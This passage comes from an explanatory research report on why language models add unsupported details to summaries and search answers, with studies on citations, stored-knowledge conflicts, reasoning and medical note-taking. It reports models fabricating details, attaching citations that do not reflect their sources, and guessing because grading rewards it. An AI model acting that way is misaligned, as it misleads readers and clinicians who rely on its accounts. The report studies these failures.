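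There is less direct evidence for this step than for merging. Chiang and Lee measured only mix-ups between people and left false causes to later work. Leung and colleagues used a classifier that attributed 178 of the 832 wrong answers to the model misreading or misrepresenting its passages and only 34 to fabricated content, which suggests that models misuse text more often than they invent it. In one example, the system was asked what sentences two defendants had received. It gave one defendant's prison sentence and, for the other, the right to appeal within 30 days.

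### The end of a long summary

Errors may also become more common as a summary goes on. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four small models summarise Wikipedia articles. They divided each summary into five equal parts, split the sentences into atomic claims and used another model to score how strongly the article entailed each claim, from 0 to 1. For the longest articles, of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Llama 3.1 8B had these average scores:

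| Part of the summary | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

Llama's scores also dropped at the end for scientific papers and government reports. Of the four models, only Mistral 7B differed, often scoring lowest at the beginning. Scores may drop at the end because later sentences depend more on what the model has already written and less on the source. Measurements inside Llama and Mistral fit this explanation, but two models are too few to establish it.

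The scoring method may account for some of the drop. It compared each claim with one piece of the article at a time and kept the best score, so a claim that correctly combined two distant parts could still score badly. Concluding sentences probably combine distant parts more often. But summaries written by people didn't show the same decline when scored the same way.

Belem and colleagues also found that accuracy fell in later bullet points, except among the first few, which were often vague introductions. GPT-4o and Gemini tended to end with a general lesson, which would count as an error even if it was harmless. But *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in errors towards the end of outputs in one dataset. The rise seems real for some models and tasks, but it isn't a general rule.

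The order of the sources also matters, though the findings differ somewhat on which positions are most prone to error. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) reports that summaries are less faithful to documents in the middle of the input. In the study by Belem and colleagues, three of the five models were somewhat more likely to take their erroneous points from the last documents.

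### Links added afterwards

Whether a sentence came from the page it links to depends on how the system works, though readers tend to assume it did. Wallat and colleagues describe systems that write an answer first and then search for pages to support it. Others fetch pages before writing, but still choose the citations in a separate search afterwards. In both designs, the links can't show where the text came from. If the model instead writes the citations as part of the answer, they may reflect what it used, but this isn't guaranteed.

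Wallat and colleagues call a citation "correct" if the page supports the statement, and "faithful" only if the page also influenced what the model wrote. This differs from the faithfulness of a summary. Suppose a model uses knowledge from its training to answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If it then cited a page that states this fact, the citation would be correct but unfaithful. If it instead cited a page about Berlin's nightlife because the page contained the word "Berlin", the citation would be both incorrect and unfaithful.

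To see how often this happens, the researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to write answers with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if it was a random one, 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else, and 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it.

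The phrase alone supports nothing, so these citations suggest that the model was matching words. But the large gap between random and relevant documents suggests that the topic also mattered. The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, which overstates the result. The experiment measured how often one model cited documents containing planted phrases, not how many of its ordinary citations were unfaithful. The researchers acknowledge that adding the phrase may also have changed how the model produced its answer.

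In tests of five commercial agents, Zhan and colleagues separated claims that linked to the wrong page from claims that had no support. If a cited page didn't back a claim, they checked everything else the agent had visibly retrieved. Across the agents, 7–13% of claims were supported only by a page the agent hadn't cited, and 10–15% had no support at all. The researchers chose questions that tend to produce errors, so ordinary use should give lower figures.

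AI Overviews don't show all the pages the model received, and the search results are a poor guide to them. Xu and colleagues found that almost 30% of the websites cited in overviews didn't appear on the first page of results for the same search.

Correct links can make a false connection look well supported. The sentence about the ferry could have one link to the page about the last crossing and another to the article about mooring fees. A reader who opened both would find both events described, and would have to compare the dates to notice the mistake.

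### When one error leads to another

Research agents repeat these steps many times, and what they write in one round can guide the next search. An early mistake can therefore misdirect later searches and lead to more errors. Zhan and colleagues found that, for Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the process.

For every agent whose plans were visible, less than 2% of the planned steps relied on an earlier false claim. But the agents made less use of the passages they found later, even as those passages became more relevant. A page that could correct an early mistake may therefore have little effect if the agent finds it late.

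## Why does a language model fill gaps in a text it was given?

A system can find the right article about the bakery, pass all of it to the model, and still produce a summary that adds Leeds as the location of the new plant. Researchers have several explanations for such additions. The model may draw on information it learned in training, or imitate human summaries that also added facts. It may favour words that often appear together in its training text. Its training may also have rewarded guessing over admitting that information is missing. Several of these causes could contribute to the same error.

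Some experiments can identify a cause of errors because they change one thing, such as the input or the amount of reasoning, and measure whether errors change too. Other studies find only that errors correlate with something else.

### Competition from what the model knows

The knowledge a model gained in training may conflict with the text it has to summarise. Researchers can create such conflicts on purpose, so this is the easiest explanation to test.

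Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, broke facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into short items, each with a subject, a relation and an object. They then made a counterfactual version, which replaced some of the names, places or dates with other real ones, and a fictional version, which replaced some with invented ones. Nine open models turned each set of items into a few sentences of English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany. Another model, Kimi K3, rated the faithfulness of the results from 1 to 5.

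| Models | Factual input | Fictional input | Counterfactual input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |

The size of the model affected the rating much more than whether the input was true. Counterfactual input lowered the rating by only 0.05 points on average. In a sample that people also rated, Kimi's ratings were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for factual input but only 0.16 for counterfactual input, and this difference in bias could explain the whole gap. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the gap was 0.18 points, but its ratings agreed less well with people's.

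Some individual errors do look like memory overriding the text. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. It also rejected 1848 as the release year of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, on the grounds that Kryl hadn't been born yet. Both outputs make more sense than the input but are unfaithful to it. Such cases must have been fairly rare, given the averages. An instruction to treat the input as authoritative barely changed the ratings.

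Lack of knowledge may partly explain why the models didn't contradict the input, but it can't be the whole explanation. When asked to sort the items into factual, fictional and counterfactual, the small models did about as well as chance, and even the best model got only 54% right. However, the large models were almost equally faithful to inputs they had labelled counterfactual (4.92) and factual (4.94).

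In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found much larger effects. They first identified what each model "believed" by finding the answer it gave consistently when they asked in different ways. They then gave it passages that agreed with this answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One question was what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model's answer was a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a plausible alternative was the pull of Mars's gravity, and an absurd one was a dance party.

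Contradictions had little effect when the models only had to copy out the sentence that answered a question. Another task was to choose the answer that followed from the passage, which could take some rewording or inference. Every model did worse at this when the passage contradicted its stored knowledge, even though it was told to use only the passage. GPT-5.2, a recent commercial model, had the largest gap, scoring about 31 percentage points lower on absurd passages than on those that agreed with its stored knowledge. Because the researchers controlled what the passages contained, this is good evidence that stored knowledge can cause unfaithful answers.

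A passage can also influence what a model answers from memory. When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, a plausible contradiction in the passage cut its accuracy from 89% to 34%.

The two studies' results probably differ largely because their tasks did. Turning "battle, date, 2013" into a sentence is close to copying. Neither study tested summarising an article, but that takes more rewording and inference, so it may be more like the task that GPT-5.2 did badly.

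Both studies also looked mainly at contradictions, whereas over-inference usually happens where the source gives no information. A model that faithfully copies 2013 from its input might still supply 1620 if the input gave no date. Kochelka and colleagues did count unsupported additions, but their two judge models disagreed too much for the count to be conclusive. Kimi flagged additions in fewer than 1% of the large models' outputs, and DeepSeek flagged them in 3–11%.

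### Human summaries that add facts

Early summarisation models learned from collections of articles paired with human summaries. In the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues studied, each article's introductory sentence served as its summary. A journalist who gives the year of an election in the introduction has little reason to repeat it later, so once the introduction is separated from the article, the year may appear only in the summary.

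Annotators found unsupported material in 77% of the journalists' summaries and in 73–79% of those by four models trained on the collection. A model could learn from these articles and summaries that a good summary contains a few details that the article doesn't, but not where the journalist got them. That might be why the models' additions were mostly false, while the journalists' were presumably true.

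The similar percentages are only a correlation, because all four models learned from the same collection and none was trained on faithful summaries for comparison. Imitation can't explain why the models distorted something in the article more often than the journalists did (in 17% to 20% of summaries, against 7%). It also can't explain why a model that had learned from other text before it saw the BBC collection was faithful more often than a similar model that hadn't (27% against 21%), since both trained on the same summaries.

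A later experiment with medical records supplies some of the comparison missing from *On Faithfulness and Factuality* (2020). Doctors who write summaries for patients may know things that aren't in the records used for training, so their summaries can also include statements that those records don't support. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts marked the unsupported statements in 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by language models. Models further trained on summaries without such statements added fewer of their own and still kept the key information.

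This is causal evidence that unfaithful examples lead to unfaithful summaries. It is hard to judge how much this explains about current general-purpose models, because they learn from far more varied material and their developers rarely disclose which summaries it includes.

### The usual relation

Language models first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, so they favour words that usually come next. Suppose a firm is based in Leeds, and articles usually place a firm's new plant near its headquarters. "Leeds" then becomes a likely word after "opened a plant in", even when the article being summarised gives no location.

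A language model can fill a gap with what is usually true, without recalling any fact about the particular subject. When GPT-4 called Johnny "their son" in its summary of the chat between Greg and Betsy, it presumably had no stored facts about this Johnny, but adults who argue about whose turn it is to go to the kindergarten are usually parents.

An early test of how training text affects inference came from McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They gave three models pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas. The researchers then replaced the first statement with a random one about the same person and place, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". The conclusion was still true, but it no longer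 followed. (About a tenth of the random statements did happen to entail the conclusion, which adds a little noise.)

The models were about twice as likely to report a false entailment when they had separately classified the conclusion as true. In this report's terms, they confused factuality with faithfulness. They also reported 1.6 to 2 times as many false entailments when the first statement used rarer wording than the second. In ordinary text, a statement with rarer wording often does entail one with more common wording, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones and someone who sprints also runs, but word frequency doesn't determine what follows from a statement.

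Replacing the first statement shows that the models could answer yes without any support from it. The comparison between familiar and unfamiliar conclusions is weaker evidence, since these may differ in other ways. The researchers also tested changing only the names, so that "India exports tons of rice" might become "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies". The logic stayed the same, but the models' answers changed considerably, which suggests that the names triggered memorized information.

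Two of the three models, LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, were trained only to predict text, so later training can't be the sole cause. But all three models are old, and they were judging whether one statement follows from another rather than writing summaries.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the same idea mathematically. It treats the share of times that an item *k* occurs with an associated item *t* in the training text as the model's starting expectation:

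π(*t* | *k*) = *c*(*t*, *k*) / *C*(*k*)

Here *c*(*t*, *k*) is how often *t* and *k* occur together, and *C*(*k*) is the total number of such pairings for *k*. Suppose the training text connected the bakery firm with a city 100 times, and the city was Leeds 90 of those times. The expectation for Leeds would be 0.9 before the model read the new article. An error arises when a common association like this outweighs better evidence in the prompt. We can't tell from the formula how many errors in real summaries arise this way.

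### Rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and admitting ignorance scores nothing. A model therefore does best by always guessing, and developers who optimise their models for these benchmarks may be training them to guess. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

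A penalty for wrong answers would change the best strategy. If a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a guess earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that models would make errors even if their training text contained none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts after its first stage of training should be at least roughly the share of them that appeared only once in training. If 20% of the birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

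If an article gives someone's birthday, the model can copy it, regardless of how often the date appeared in training. If the article doesn't give it, any date the model adds is a guess. So the argument about birthdays helps explain why an added detail is often wrong, but not why the model adds it at all.

The argument about grading applies better to a model that was given a text. Kalai and colleagues point out that it also applies to models with search, because the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search doesn't find a clear answer. This would fit the experiment by Belem and colleagues in which models summarised subtopics that none of the documents discussed.

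This explanation fits an ordinary summary less well. Someone who asks where the plant is wants a location or an admission that the article doesn't give one, but someone who asks for a summary would probably never notice that the location was missing, so the model can leave it out without penalty. Benchmarks would encourage the model to add a location only if a habit of guessing in exams carried over to summaries, or if graders rewarded extra detail in summaries.

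Training on human preferences might reward unsupported detail. People compare answers, and the model learns to produce more of the kind they choose, which may be answers that seem complete and confident. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns benchmarks, and they note that preference training has reduced some errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories. They do reproduce results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where its confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. This is weak evidence about summaries, since it covers only one model's confidence in exam answers.

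The mathematics shows what the grading rewards, but not whether the grading causes over-inference. Testing that would require training the same model under both kinds of grading and counting the additions in its summaries, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* contains no such experiment.

### Copying and recall inside the model

Researchers can also look at what happens inside a model as it generates text. A typical language model has many layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier in the text, and some of them, called copying heads, mostly carry words forward. Feed-forward networks then process the result and seem to store much of what the model learned in training.

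Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, devised a measure for each part. For every attention head, they compared the meaning of the source words it focused on most with the meaning of the word the model was writing. The closer the match, the more the model seemed to be using the source. For every feed-forward network, they measured how much it changed the model's prediction of the next word, as a rough sign of how much stored knowledge it added.

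They applied both measures to answers by Llama 2 7B, a small model, in which people had marked hallucinations. For 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads, the link to the source was weaker on average in answers with hallucinations. The feed-forward networks in the later layers changed the prediction more in those answers. Attention heads often focused on the relevant text but its content was lost in later steps, so missing the relevant text was not the main reason for the weak link.

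These are correlations, so the researchers also interfered with the model. Disrupting the copying heads and strengthening the later feed-forward networks reduced the probability of correct answers more than interfering with other parts did. This shows that these parts matter for correct answers, but not that they cause hallucinations in normal use, because the researchers measured the probability of correct answers and didn't count new errors. Damaging a part that copies words from the source would probably make faithful answers less likely even if something else usually causes the errors.

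In a second, more informative intervention, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the later feed-forward networks whenever the two measures suggested that a hallucination was likely. In a comparison by GPT-4o, the modified models hallucinated somewhat less than the unmodified ones. This is evidence that the balance between copying and recall affects hallucination, at least in the three Llama models they tested, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters.

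The name of the second measure, "parametric knowledge score", may overstate what it measures. A feed-forward network can change a prediction without recalling any particular fact, for example by favouring a common phrase, so a high score fits the explanation about usual relations equally well. Sun, Zang and colleagues also found that Llama copied more and added less when it had already learned the right answer than when it hadn't and hallucinated. In their data, then, the problem was less conflicting knowledge than missing knowledge.

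### Does reasoning make summaries less faithful?

Working through a text step by step might help a model detect that a detail is missing. It might also give the model more chances to make inferences and report them as facts.

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested this on 100 items sampled from each of eight collections, including news, chats, scientific papers and chapters of novels. They asked GPT-4.1 for summaries, using either a simple request or one of eight strategies, such as planning first or revising a draft. They also tested o1, o3 and GPT-5, which have built-in reasoning. They used two automatic measures, SummaC and AlignScore, to estimate how well the source supported each summary.

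Revising a draft or choosing the best of several drafts brought GPT-4.1's summaries closest to those written by people when the model had no examples to follow. But most of the prompting strategies scored fairly low on faithfulness, while simply asking for a summary scored above average. The model was the same throughout, so the strategies probably caused the difference.

Summarising a text section by section and then combining the results can turn a limited claim into a general one. GPT-4.1 used this method on a guide to cutting vegetables into thin sticks. The guide recommended a length of 2–3 inches for cooking and allowed longer pieces for eating raw, but the final summary gave 2–3 inches as the length for all sticks.

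The models with built-in reasoning did better. GPT-5 had the highest average faithfulness on both measures. People rated its faithfulness 4.42 out of 5, while GPT-4.1 scored 3.98 when it had to extract important sentences first. Reasoning may not explain the difference, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in many other ways.

The more useful comparison is between different amounts of reasoning in the same model. When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, both faithfulness measures fell, AlignScore more steeply, and the summaries came no closer to the human ones. They repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using three limits on the length of its reasoning:

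| Reasoning limit | News, AlignScore | News, SummaC | Scientific papers, AlignScore | Scientific papers, SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 256 tokens | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Measured by AlignScore, summaries became more faithful with a little reasoning and less faithful with more. Measured by SummaC, news summaries hardly changed, while summaries of scientific papers were most faithful with the most reasoning. At least one of these measures must be misleading, and there are no human ratings to check them against. The researchers also ran each setting only once. The experiments are good evidence that extra reasoning doesn't reliably make summaries more faithful, but weaker evidence that it generally makes them less faithful.

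*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) compared 28 models. The models with reasoning wrote more complete and concise summaries than others of similar size, but with a greater risk of hallucination. This is roughly the opposite of how GPT-5 compared with GPT-4.1. Comparing models, as public leaderboards do, can't isolate the effect of reasoning because the models also differ in training.

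Yuan and Zhang suspect that too much reasoning leads a model to "over-think" the source and fill gaps that didn't need filling. One could test this by checking whether the added claims first appeared in the model's reasoning. Yuan and Zhang couldn't do that with GPT-5 because they had access only to its output.

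## When may a summary state something its source only implies?

GPT-4 called Johnny "their son" in its summary of Greg and Betsy's chat. Whether that was wrong depends on the standard. Under a strict standard, a summary may state only what its source states or entails. Under a permissive one, it may also state what a sensible reader would conclude and add true background that helps people follow the story. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues saw no consensus among researchers on whether true additions were acceptable, and later studies still apply different standards.

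### What people leave unsaid

The strict view has trouble with ordinary conversation. In an example from *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025), Diane asks Sophie whether she would like to go to a party, and Sophie answers, "I am too tired." Almost anyone would take this as a no, but it doesn't strictly entail one, since Sophie could add "but I'll come anyway" without contradicting herself. Paul Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature. Speakers can cancel an implicature, but not what their words entail. A strictly faithful summary could report that Sophie said she was too tired, but not that she turned Diane down, which is the point of the exchange.

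Under Grice's maxim of quantity, speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. The maxim also provides the best argument for the permissive view. Someone who reads only the summary doesn't know who Johnny is, so a summariser who follows the maxim has a reason to explain who he is.

However, the summariser may not know either. Greg and Betsy would be just as silent about the relationship if Johnny were a nephew who lived with them. Grice also had a maxim of quality, which is that people should not say things they lack evidence for. Readers assume a summary follows this maxim too, so they will probably think the chat made the relationship clear.

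Havaldar and colleagues want automatic checkers to accept conclusions like Sophie's refusal but label them as implied. They trained a model on each of four standard collections of entailment examples, in which only 4–16% of the entailments were implied. In a new test, these models recognised 91–98% of explicit entailments but only 50–71% of implied ones. A checker may therefore apply a strict standard that nobody chose, simply because of its training examples.

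Some of the team's own examples show how easily a permissive standard can count a likely guess as implied. In one, Teresa asks her colleague Alicia on a Friday whether she wants to hang out later, and Alicia says she could do with a stiff drink. The new collection treats this reply as implying that Alicia hopes to spend time with Teresa. She probably does, but she might want to have the drink at home.

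### When the inference is a diagnosis

The view that a summary may state what its source only implies is hardest to defend in medicine. In an example from *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), a patient with a cough also reports frequent urination and a large appetite, and the doctor diagnoses diabetes insipidus. A model's summary adds that the cough is probably a secondary symptom of the underlying condition, though the doctor never said so. A clinician who believed the summary might not investigate the cough and could miss a separate lung disease.

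The scoring rules in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) would count this as a hallucination. They forbid unsupported inferences about time or cause, and diagnoses that are absent from the input. They also require every claim to be medically correct.

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that such rules rest on a misunderstanding of what a medical note is for. Their example is a patient with burning pain after meals who has taken ibuprofen every day for six months without food. The doctor may never say "peptic ulcer" or "reflux", but would normally write down a working diagnosis. A note without one would be faithful to the conversation but less useful to the next doctor. The researchers also worry that penalising such inferences would teach models to leave them out.

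This is a good argument for letting the doctor draw the inference, but a weaker one for letting the software do it. The note is supposed to record the doctor's judgement, which the software can only guess if the doctor didn't say it aloud. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a trial of note-taking software in outpatient care. One doctor complained that it "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". Staff also noticed that it sometimes leaned towards particular diagnoses and their typical features. So an inferred diagnosis can be medically reasonable and still misreport what the doctor thought.

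### Additions that are true

News summaries differ because the material they add is often public knowledge. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker". The summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The added details were correct and would help many readers.

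To find out how common such additions were, the researchers examined the 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries that BART wrote of BBC articles. If the article didn't support a detail, they looked it up on Wikipedia or Google and counted it as false if they found nothing to confirm it.

| Type of detail | Share |
|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% |
| Not in the article, but true | 15.5% |
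| Not in the article, and false or unconfirmed | 14.8% |
| Misused from the article | 1.9% |

These additions were true far more often than those Maynez and colleagues had found, also in summaries of BBC articles. Much of the difference probably comes from their counting method. They judged whole summaries, so a single false detail made a summary count as false, and they accepted a summary as true only if all three annotators agreed. BART may also have learned more facts than the models they tested.

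Cao and colleagues use their result to defend true additions, but it also supports the strict view, because only about half of the added details were true. A reader who trusted one without checking it had about an even chance of being wrong. The count also leaves out invented causes and motives, which are harder to check than a first name.

A permissive system would therefore need some way to tell true additions from false ones. Cao and colleagues compared two probabilities for each detail *e*, where *c* is the rest of the summary and *S* is the source:

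prior = P(*e* | *c*), posterior = P(*e* | *c*, *S*)

A detail is probably true if reading the source makes it much more likely. For example, an article about "Mr Juncker" and the European Parliament makes "Jean-Claude" more likely, even though it never gives his first name. A classifier based mainly on how likely each detail was with and without the source judged truth correctly for 91% of details. This was a modest improvement on calling every detail true, which would have been right about 85% of the time.

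### Context or fabrication?

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, object to scoring summaries against their sources alone because they think it treats context that a writer adds on purpose like something a model makes up. They compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of texts. Four automatic methods split the summaries into claims and checked them, once against the source alone and once against the source and the web.

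When the checkers could use only the source as evidence, the human summaries scored about 0.06 higher than the average model on four of the collections, on a scale from 0 to 1. The exception was a collection of news articles about scientific papers, where the human summaries scored 0.69 and the models scored between 0.72 and 0.75. When the checkers could also use the web, the human score on that collection rose to about the level of the others.

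Grice's maxim of quantity would predict this. Scientists writing for other scientists leave out what their readers already know, and a journalist has to put it back. The experiment is good evidence that a source-only check can penalize accurate explanations.

It is weaker evidence for the other half of the argument, that models more often fabricate what they add. Human summaries did score higher than the models' when web evidence was available, but the models may have lost points for distorting the source rather than for adding to it. Using web evidence also means testing whether a summary is true, not whether it is faithful to its source. A summary of a cancer study could then get credit for well-known facts about cancer that the study never mentions, which is little help to someone who wants to know what the study found.

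What a summary may add also depends on the model's instructions. Liu and colleagues invited the models to explain technical terms when summarizing the science articles. For the other four collections, they told the models not to use information from outside the source, so checking those summaries against only the source tested whether the models had followed instructions.

### FaithBench and its grey areas

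*FaithBench* tried to record disagreements about inference instead of settling them. Its team, led by researchers at the company Vectara, took summaries by ten models from the data for Vectara's hallucination leaderboard. Five automatic checkers judged the summaries, and the team kept passages for which the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Some passages were designed to trick models by combining facts about unrelated people in the same profession. After the team removed garbled passages, 66 remained, with 660 summaries.

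Eleven annotators, about half of them graduate students and the rest engineers, marked doubtful passages in the summaries with one of three labels:

| Label | Meaning | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable | People may disagree on whether it is an error | A train was 2 hours and 45 minutes late. | It was almost 3 hours late. |
| Benign | Unsupported, but reasonable and acceptable to a reader | Tesla's Model S costs $79,000. | Tesla makes the Model S. |
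| Unwanted | A clear error with no such excuse | Penguins can't fly. | No birds can fly. |

The annotators worked alone first and then discussed their differences. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Before the discussions, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Afterward, it was 0.75 for the labels "consistent" and "unwanted", 0.68 when the team counted benign summaries as consistent, and 0.58 when the team made "questionable" a third category.

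The published examples show why agreement was hard. One passage mentions *Finding Dory* and its director without calling it a film. A summary added the word "film", and the annotators labelled the addition benign. Another passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases by 22 February 2020, with cases in every Chinese province. A summary called them cases of a disease, and the annotators labelled that unwanted because the passage doesn't specify one. Both additions are correct, and most readers would recognise COVID-19 at least as easily as *Finding Dory*.

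Automatic checkers did at best slightly better than guessing on these summaries. Their balanced accuracy, which averages their success on faithful and unfaithful summaries, was between 45% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the team had chosen summaries on which several of these checkers disagreed, so low scores were to be expected and don't show how well a checker does on ordinary summaries. The figures also date from 2024.

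### One set of summaries, several error rates

The three labels allow three standards for counting errors in the same summaries. For four of the ten models, the table gives the share of summaries with at least one error.

| Model | Unwanted only | Also questionable | Also benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
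| Phi-3 mini | 64% | 74% | 79% |

All of these rates are high because the summaries were hard cases, but the ranking of the models depends on which additions count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than Phi-3 mini, a small model, when only unwanted additions counted, but worse when benign ones counted too. A buyer who looked at only one of the two rates could pick the wrong model for the job.

Ding and colleagues later relabelled many of the same documents and summaries because they found the definitions of "benign" and "questionable" too vague. In their best example, golfers at the Masters made five holes-in-one in a day, which equalled a record, and Camilo Villegas made two of them. According to one summary, Villegas tied the record with his two. This is wrong, but of four FaithBench annotators, two had called it questionable and one benign. When annotators have a label for doubtful cases,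 they may use it for errors they haven't fully worked out.

In the new labelling, 15% of sentences across all the models contradicted the source or contained made-up information. The error rate rises to about 25% if it includes sentences that were ambiguous or needed outside knowledge, and to about 38% if it also includes the 13% that the source implied but didn't state. For GPT-5, the first two rates were 6% and 22%.

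The difference is even larger for the medical notes. Vachhani and colleagues at Augnito, which sells software for writing such notes, had a language model check notes from 100 consultations. The model judged 35.2% of claims to be hallucinated when told to flag everything the conversation didn't directly state, but only 9.1% when told to accept reasonable medical inferences. The second figure is close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

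Only part of that drop comes from a different view of inference. The second checker also had reference data on drug names, so it could recognise Glucophage and metformin as the same drug, and it searched every part of the consultation for evidence. The first had sometimes missed evidence, such as an allergy recorded in another section. The second checker and the human annotators had similar averages, but they may have objected to different claims.

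### Marked, harmless and easy to check

A compromise would be to allow an inference if the summary marks it as one, little depends on it and the reader can check it. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes a system with some of these features, Abridge's commercial software for drafting medical notes from recorded consultations. Abridge's guidelines class an inference as reasonable if other interpretations are highly unlikely, and as questionable if they are plausible. The guidelines also include a separate rating for the harm an unsupported claim could cause. The software links statements to evidence in the conversation, and the clinician reviews the note before it enters the patient's record.

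Marking an inference helps only if readers can see whose inference it is. The summary of the patient with the cough contained the word "likely", but a reader would assume that the doctor had been unsure, not that the software had added the idea. It would be much safer to write "The doctor did not say what caused the cough".

It can be hard to judge in advance whether an inference is harmless. Guessing "their son" is harmless in a summary of a family chat, but it might not be in a summary of a custody dispute. Medical notes contain both trivial and dangerous errors. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences from notes by language models and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They judged that 44% of these hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. A rule that allowed inferences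 in "low-stakes documents" would not account for this, because the stakes depend on the claim.

Checking an inference takes knowledge as well as evidence. Abridge's example of a reasonable inference is a note that mentions diabetes after a conversation about metformin and HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. A link to that conversation would show that nobody said "diabetes". But to see that the inference could be wrong, the reader has to know that doctors also prescribe metformin for prediabetes. The clinician who saw the patient can easily correct the note, but someone reading an AI Overview may have to compare several pages on an unfamiliar subject to check an inference.

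The compromise should also allow an inference only when the summary needs it. This follows from the second half of Grice's maxim, which is to say no more than necessary. A summary of Diane and Sophie's exchange is nearly useless without the inference that Sophie isn't coming, but "Greg asks Betsy to pick up Johnny from kindergarten" doesn't need to call Johnny "their son".

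## How can a checker tell whether a source supports a claim?

To check by hand the 7,583 overviews that Xu and colleagues collected, someone would have to follow roughly 60,000 links. Researchers leave most of this work to checkers, which are programs that judge whether a text supports a claim. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "It cut 200 jobs" becomes "The bakery firm cut 200 jobs".
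3. Find the passages most likely to support the claim.
4. Judge whether they do.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Many checkers skip some of these steps, for example by judging whole sentences instead of atomic claims.

The usual score is the support rate:

support rate = supported claims / all claims

For the bakery summary, it was 2/5, or 40%. FActScore, a widely used measure from 2023, and the faithfulness score in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* both work this way.

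### Scoring citations

When an answer contains links, researchers also want to know whether each link belongs where it is. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines two common measures:

citation recall = sentences that their cited passages entail / all sentences

citation precision = citations that help support their sentence / all citations

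Suppose one page reports that the bakery firm opened a plant in March, and another that it cut 200 jobs in April. An answer has one sentence about the plant, with a link to the first page, and one about the job cuts, with links to both. Citation recall is 2/2, because the links fully support both sentences. Citation precision is 2/3, because the page about the plant does nothing for the sentence about the cuts. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines the two measures into an F1 score:

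F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here that gives 0.8.

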